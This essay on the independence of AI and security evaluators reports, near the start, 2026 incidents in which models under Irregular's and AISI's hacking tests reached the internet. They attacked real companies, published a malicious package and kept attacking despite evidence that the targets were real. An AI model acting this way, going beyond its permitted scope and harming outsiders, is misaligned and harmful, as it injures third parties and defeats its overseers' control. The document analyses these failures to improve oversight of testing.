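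In 2026 it emerged that several developers' models had broken into real organisations while taking Irregular's tests. The models had instructions to find a secret in a simulated network. The developers had told them they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were open to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a separate OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents, and by 24 July it had found three. It told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving one of OpenAI's models.

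Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta confirmed an incident the same week. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients had been affected. Google, another affected client, confirmed in mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

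*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. The public learned the full list of four developers about seven weeks later, and until then the incidents looked like separate failures.

Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's began earlier. The earliest in its July report was from April. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found another from January, which its first search had missed. It then screened about 481 million records and found no others as serious. So for several months neither Irregular nor its client noticed a model attacking strangers. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed either.

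In a review published later in August, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for one part of the problem, a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular also promised better documentation, better monitoring of logs and a longer paper on good practice. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the fix had been straightforward (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*).

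The review didn't give the number of incidents. Irregular argued that they came from "a single evaluation scenario" and so weren't really separate. That is hard to reconcile with the three different scenarios in Anthropic's account. In one, Claude attacked the company whose name had made it a target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

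Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Critics had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's espionage report. An evaluator that sells its services has much the same reasons as any other vendor to say little about its failures.

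Irregular has a reasonable defence of risky tests in general. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. This supports giving models internet access on purpose and watching them closely, but it doesn't justify giving them access by accident.

Irregular and Anthropic share the blame. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly. It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why most of the models kept attacking.

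Public testers can also lose control of a test. In July AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI stopped the tests on 28 July, soon after its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and published a report a week later. AISI's mistake was also serious, but outsiders learned much more about it because the report named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times AISI detected them.

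### When testers share a supplier

Before July, four AI developers could each have said truthfully that an outside company had tested their model's hacking ability. Where those tests ran in Irregular's environment, they were closer to one independent check than to the four a reader might have assumed.

Suppose any test environment has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault that nobody notices. If four developers use four unrelated environments, the chance that all four contain such a fault is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. If all four use the same environment, the chance is 5%.

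The same reasoning applies to scores. An open internet connection could raise a model's score, if the model looks up a solution, or lower it, if the model wastes its attempt attacking the wrong company. The error could affect every client's results. If four models then got similar scores, the agreement would look like confirmation even if the fault caused it. Harrow would have this problem if it hired two laboratories to retest its scanner and both rented the same set of target programs from one supplier.

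A tester's independence from the vendor is separate from its independence from other testers. Irregular had no obvious stake in which developer's model did best, but that did not make its tests independent of one another. AISI's tests were a better check on Irregular's because AISI had built its own simulated networks. Both organisations had trouble with internet access, but for different reasons.

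Sharing a supplier has some advantages. Building a realistic network is expensive, and a specialist can spread the cost over several clients. Models are also easier for developers to compare if they all take the same test. Once Irregular knew about the fault, it could warn OpenAI within two days, whereas four unconnected suppliers might have repeated the mistake without warning each other.

A column in SC Media proposes contract terms that would keep these advantages and reduce the risk. Evaluators would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment and its network settings. They would have to tell a client about any serious fault found in an environment the client had used, even if it was found during someone else's test, and identify which of the client's past runs the fault had affected. These terms would help clients after a failure, but readers of a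 published score would still need to know which environment produced it.

The group reviewing these incidents is also small. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, with access to its records and staff. METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR may well be the best organisation for each job, but if it tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it could do so in all four pieces of work. A reader who counts them as four separate opinions will therefore be too confident.

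## Disclosure and the rules for calling an evaluator independent

A university's name can make a study look independent even when a company helped write it. In April 2025 the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper on ransomware. Two of its four authors belonged to MIT Sloan's cybersecurity research group, and the other two were a co-founder and a threat researcher at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

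*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers who used AI carried out 80.83% of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks. A high figure benefits a company that sells defences.

### Counting groups instead of attacks

A figure like this needs evidence about individual attacks, but Siegel and colleagues classified whole criminal groups. They labelled eight groups as users of AI and counted all 2,272 attacks those groups made in 2024, including 815 by LockBit, the largest group. By this method, all 815 would count as AI attacks if one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to polish an email.

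The evidence for the labels was also thin. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, the authors cited a web page with "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, which is a forecast about the following year. They also treated ordinary criminal competence as a sign of AI, crediting AI models with LockBit's habit of striking at night, at weekends and on holidays, which attackers can do without AI. They described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

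The total of 2,811 has a problem of its own. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI associated" ransomware groups, which are the eight already counted plus Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. Adding these gives

2,272 + 340 + 199 = 2,811

This is exactly the number the paper gives for all recorded ransomware attacks. The total therefore seems to leave out every group beyond the ten, and 80.83% seems to be the share of those ten groups' attacks made by eight of them. Since the later table associates all ten with AI, the same method would give 100%. Neither percentage estimates how much ransomware involves AI.

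Someone could easily have added up the wrong column by honest mistake. But the error produced a dramatic number, and authors have less reason to recheck a number that helps them.

### The critics and the withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He complained that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and said that he monitors many of these groups and knows it isn't true. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the method.

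Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's most useful argument, which is that companies that investigate break-ins consistently find that attackers get in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody has updated. This is good evidence that AI isn't the main way in. It doesn't rule out that criminals use AI for other parts of an attack, such as writing to victims, so it doesn't establish the correct percentage.

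MIT Sloan removed the paper and put up a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title, Techzine reported. Siegel said that he and his co-authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point suggests that there was not yet a way to measure it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper giving a figure to two decimal places.

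According to Techzine, observers also saw a possible conflict of interest because Safe Security was funding the collaboration and two MIT professors sat on its board. The paper's title page discloses that two authors worked for Safe Security, but it doesn't mention the funding or the board seats. It doesn't list either MIT author as a professor, so the board members may have been colleagues rather than authors. That would make the conflict less direct, but readers who trusted the paper because of MIT's name would still have wanted to know about it.

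The university's name probably gave the claim more credibility than Safe Security's could have. Pixel Envy pointed out that TechRadar had repeated the claim uncritically when the paper came out, and that the same reporter's later article about the withdrawal didn't mention this.

### A fuller declaration

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda by authors from RAND, Irregular and other organisations, handled its conflicts of interest much better. Gekker and colleagues named the recommendations that could bring business to their employers. For Irregular, these included specifications for red-teaming, protocols for auditing AI companies, partnerships between government and industry, and more security standards. For Watertight AI, they were those on managing, restricting and verifying AI agents.

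Readers can use the declaration to compare the agenda's top ten priorities with the two companies' businesses, which a list of employers alone wouldn't allow. Five of the ten match what one of the two companies sells. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the ranking.

The overlap doesn't show that the ranking is biased. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere contributed to it, and they might have chosen the same priorities anyway. People who think a problem is important also tend to start companies that work on it. But a reader checking for bias now knows which five items to look at first.

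RAND's reviewers read the declaration before they began. They had to consider whether the design of the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could favour the companies concerned, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Telling reviewers is probably more valuable than telling readers, because reviewers can ask for changes before publication.

The declaration lists no interest for one co-author, who works for Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products. The company might also gain from several of the recommendations.

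### What a warning can do

Disclosure lets readers know that a result might be biased, but it doesn't correct the result. If Siegel and colleagues had declared the funding and the board seats on the first page, they would still have counted all 815 LockBit attacks as AI attacks. If Harrow discloses that it picked its own 100 programs, readers can reasonably doubt that it would exploit 40% of other programs, but they can't tell whether the right figure is 35% or 5%.

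Most reports of drug trials name the company that paid, and sponsored trials still favour the sponsor's product. Disclosure can even backfire. In experiments published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The advisers who wanted high guesses exaggerated more when the guessers knew about this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so the disclosure left them worse off.

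Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, or may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. Either explanation could apply to a vendor. But a security team can try a scanner on its own software before buying it, whereas participants guessing at the coins in a jar couldn't get a second opinion or look at the jar again. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they only weakly support ending it.

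Authors with a conflict of interest can also give up some of their control. The cardiology organisations that write American treatment guidelines let a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Iterate.ai did something similar when it left its own products out of the IBIB ranking. A scanner company that helps write a benchmark could contribute its expertise but let its co-authors choose the flaws.

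### AEF-1

The organisations that test AI models have begun to write their own rules. The best known is AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Its members want to qualify as independent evaluators under the definition the Forum wrote. Professions often start this way, because few other people know the work, but it gives outsiders reason to read the rules closely.

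AEF-1's main conditions cover the following:

- Control. The company that provides the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Equity. The evaluator has to disclose financial stakes, including any stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator.
- Employment. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor.
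- Other conflicts. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- Time. The standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

The last of these shows how the checklist can help. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, used it to report on its work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but it got four. That was a fifth of the standard's suggested time, so SecureBio tested less than it might have. Without the checklist, readers might have assumed that the assessment was thorough, though reporting the shortage didn't get SecureBio any more time.

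In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with further conditions. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" and have full editorial control. Under the letter's minimum terms, leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or give them any reward that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also publish their methods, findings and terms of access.

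An arrangement that Anthropic had announced days earlier would probably fail this test. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which also had a deal with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. Accenture therefore stood to earn money if the products it was evaluating succeeded. According to NPR, neither company acknowledged the potential conflict in its press release. Accenture referred NPR to the press releases, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

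### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's own members would also struggle to pass. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the links between those members, AI companies and donors. He found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and then for a charity that funds AI research. A METR board member had previously advised Transluce.

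Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if a charity with ties to BP and Shell funded the groups that checked those companies' safety.

The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it is less helpful for predicting bias. An oil company wants its products to look safe, while a donor who owns shares in an AI company and also fears that AI could be catastrophic has reasons to welcome both reassuring and alarming findings. Evaluators funded by such donors might go easy on the companies, or they might exaggerate the danger because alarming results justify their work. Bak-Coleman also has a view on the danger, and describes claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank". He didn't show that any particular evaluation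 was wrong, and said that his point was about the structure rather than anyone's intentions.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he then searched the standard for loopholes. He complained that its 39 references are nearly all about AI and ignore decades of research on conflicts of interest in other fields. His specific objections vary in strength.

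Bak-Coleman's objection about past jobs is the most convincing. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so someone who left OpenAI last month can answer "no". Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well, and PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gave the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the old job. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, which surely includes a recent job, but the checklist should still cover recent jobs explicitly because its purpose is to catch what people forget or would rather not mention.

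The same goes for job offers. According to Bak-Coleman, one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's 2026 assessment of the company, and METR answered "no" to the question about employment. That answer was correct because the evaluator didn't yet work for Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered the information, to its credit. A less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the same checklist without mentioning the job talks.

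He also noticed that the rule about control covers only the company whose system is being tested, so Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI without breaking it. His example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in 2025 and OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 is better on this point than he suggests. It would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, as he acknowledged, and he had no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The September letter also covers most of what the rule misses, because it rules out ownership or governance by any leading AI company. Neither document bans a competitor from holding a minority stake.

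His objection about donors applies to both documents. AEF-1's rule on control covers the provider of the system, and the letter's minimum conditions cover AI companies, so neither covers a donor who owns a large part of an AI company. The Forum could fix this by asking evaluators to list their largest donors and any significant stakes those donors hold in the companies under review. Evaluators could ask donors about their stakes, though they might not always be able to find out.

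Future access is the hardest problem to solve with a rule. An evaluator may soften a report because it hopes the company will invite it back. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this pressure after investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The letter forbids any "reward contingent on the evaluator's findings", and another invitation might count as one, but no company would put that condition in writing. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return, but that would be true of nearly every evaluator, so readers would learn little.

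Bak-Coleman combined several of these in a story about a man who starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job. The checklist has no question that would specifically reveal any of this. The story is far-fetched, but each part resembles something that happens in a small industry.

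A larger gap is that the rules were not designed for most security research. They apply when one organisation evaluates another's AI system, so they don't cover a study by Harrow of its own scanner, although they would apply reasonably well to a laboratory that Harrow hired. They also don't cover the ransomware paper, because its subject was criminals and there was no provider to be independent of.

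### METR and its hosts

METR is a good test of these rules because it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest and discloses others. It takes donations rather than payment from AI companies, but it uses the free tokens they provide for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR would lose resources for its other work as well as the chance to evaluate that company.

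METR made much the same point in an earlier report that NPR quotes. It wrote that free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in that evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. METR deserves credit for publishing details that most organisations would find embarrassing.

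METR has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy with a sensible test. Staff are asked to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman quoted this test against METR because he thinks many outsiders would. But METR's staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think, and they know and like the people involved. They could get a better answer by asking some outsiders.

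In practice, METR could cut its ties only so far. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people with expertise have usually had contact with the companies. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, said there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked for an AI company or had a friend at one might leave very few people able to do the job.

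METR's largest recent project shows what this kind of independence makes possible. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, and stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

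Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that METR worries about.

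This is a reasonable argument, but a company could use it to hide almost anything, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. METR did tell them how much was missing, which is far better than publishing a report that looks complete but isn't. Shortly before, METR had accepted worse terms, which would have let Anthropic veto its entire October review.

METR's independence is hard to judge by whether its findings hurt Anthropic, because it is unclear whether they helped or hurt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might be delighted to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast. The same finding was awkward for its chief executive, who had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR also criticized Anthropic's public risk report, concluding that it "overall understates" the acceleration. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic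 would probably have left that out.

METR's conclusions appear to be its own, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Neither a donor with no stake in AI nor a longer cooling-off period for former employees would have changed Anthropic's control over disclosure.

### Paying evaluators without the client

The usual proposal for making an evaluator less dependent on the company that pays it is to put a third party between them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

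Under their plan, each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. For a company investing $19 billion to $100 billion, that is $9.5 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Evaluators that work with a single company would rotate after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

The plan would address Irregular's need for repeat clients. It would do much less for METR, which depends on access. Koivula and Tlaie wrote that evaluators must have enough access, but a fund can't make a company grant it. The companies could also stop contributing if they disliked the results, unless a law or contract prevented it. Rotation helps only if there are enough qualified evaluators.

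Public funding has the same limitation. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need fees from anyone it tests, but it still needed Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who controls access to an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial evaluator, such as Irregular | The AI company | The AI company |
| Donor-funded evaluator, such as METR | Donors, with free model use from the company | The AI company |
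| Pooled fund | Several AI companies, through the fund | The AI company |
| Government body, such as the UK institute | Taxpayers | The AI company |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be would change this.

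Security products are a more promising case because a laboratory with enough money can buy a subscription to Harrow's scanner and test it without Harrow's cooperation. Paying the laboratory from a common fund would then remove most of its dependence on Harrow. Vendors could contribute in proportion to their sales, since few of them spend much on developing general-purpose AI. They could still comment on whether the laboratory had configured each product properly, but no single vendor could choose the laboratory or withhold its report.

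For this to work, the laboratory also needs a right to publish. CrowdStrike failed to stop NSS Labs in court, but a small laboratory or a lone academic might give in at the first letter from a lawyer. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where speakers called for *safe harbours*, which are promises or laws that protect people who test a system in good faith. They noted that software security was well ahead of AI, with established ways to report flaws, legal protections and bug bounties. Those arrangements mostly protect people who look for flaws in software, so someone who publishes an unflattering comparison of two scanners might need different protection.

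### What the new laws cover

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a register of AI evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

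The legislators know about the conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member behind the laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. A register can help if it requires evaluators to declare their clients, owners and other business publicly in one place. It would be less useful as a mark of approval, because an evaluator can meet every condition for entry and still want its largest client to renew its contract.

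Standards and a register govern evaluators, but they don't by themselves oblige any company to hire one or to publish the evaluator's findings. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary and concerns the safety of their AI systems.

These measures would therefore miss most vendor-run security research. A company isn't acting as anyone's evaluator when it tests its own scanner on programs it chose and announces the result in a press release, or when it counts ransomware attacks with a university's help. MIT Sloan withdrew the ransomware paper because security researchers who knew the criminal groups read it and objected in public, though no rule required them to.
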